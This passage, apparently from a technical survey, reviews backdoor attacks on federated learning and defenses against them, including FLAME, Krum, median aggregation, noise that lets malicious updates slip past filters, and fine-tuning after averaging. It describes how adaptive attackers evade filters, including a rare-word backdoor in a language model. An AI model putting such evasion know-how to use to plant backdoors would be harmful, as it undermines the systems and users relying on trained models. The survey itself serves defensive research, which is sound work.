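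Filters are less useful against attackers whose updates resemble honest ones. Qiao and colleagues' adaptive triggers reached a backdoor accuracy above 99% under FLAME on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and DOPA reached the same level on CIFAR-10. Other rules work better against particular attacks. Taking the median of each parameter stopped Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoor, because most clients leave those embeddings unchanged. Applying the median only to the embeddings still made aggregation take four to five times as long. Multi-Krum also stopped the backdoor when fewer than 10% of the clients were malicious, but it lowered main-task accuracy by about seven points.

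### When noise hides malicious updates from the filter

Noise can also help malicious updates get past a filter. Li and colleagues tested FLAME on handwritten digits in a system where honest clients clipped their gradients and added noise during local training. In each round, 20% of the 30 clients were malicious. When the malicious clients left out the noise, FLAME kept only 2% of their updates and 70% of the honest ones, and backdoor accuracy was 11%. When they added the same noise as the honest clients, FLAME kept 37% of their updates and 59% of the honest ones, and backdoor accuracy rose to 69%.

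This result concerns noise that clients add themselves to protect single training examples. Li and colleagues point out that it does not carry over to client-level privacy with noise added only by the server, because the updates clients submit then contain no noise to disguise an attack. Adding strong server noise on top of the clients' noise cut the success of the paper's strongest attack from 99.9% to 42%, but it was impractical because it also cut main-task accuracy from 88% to 11%. An operator who wants to filter updates should therefore have the server add the noise after filtering, if clients are willing to trust the server.

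### Removing backdoors after averaging

Clipping and filtering both act on updates before they reach the model. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this always leaves room for an attacker, because any rule that lets the model learn must accept some updates, and so will also accept a malicious update that is close enough to the honest ones. They propose that the server then fine-tune the averaged model on a small clean dataset. This removes weakly planted backdoors but has trouble with strong ones, which the filter should already have stopped.

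Fenaux and colleagues measure an attack's strength by the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Suppose the filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. An attack can then succeed only if its $\delta$ lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, there is no such range. They state this last case as a conjecture.

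The experiments used 20 clients and an attacker who knows the defense, its settings and every honest update in the round. Attacks adapted to 13 existing defenses, including FLAME, broke each one with at most four malicious clients, and in some cases with one. Fine-tuning combined with any of three filters, FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics (which also removes outliers), withstood every attack with up to eight malicious clients.

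Fine-tuning needs clean data. Fenaux and colleagues used up to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, or 4% of the training set. In Lian and colleagues' experiments with only 100 clean images, ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoors in place. A stronger repair method, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced backdoor accuracy to between 12% and 58% but lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Edge-case backdoors could be harder to remove, since a small clean dataset is unlikely to contain the rare inputs they target.

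Fine-tuning is compatible with secure aggregation because it works on the averaged model, but the three filters in the successful combinations are not compatible. A federated system on phones that uses secure aggregation could still combine clipping with fine-tuning, but that pair is not among the three combinations that withstood every attack.
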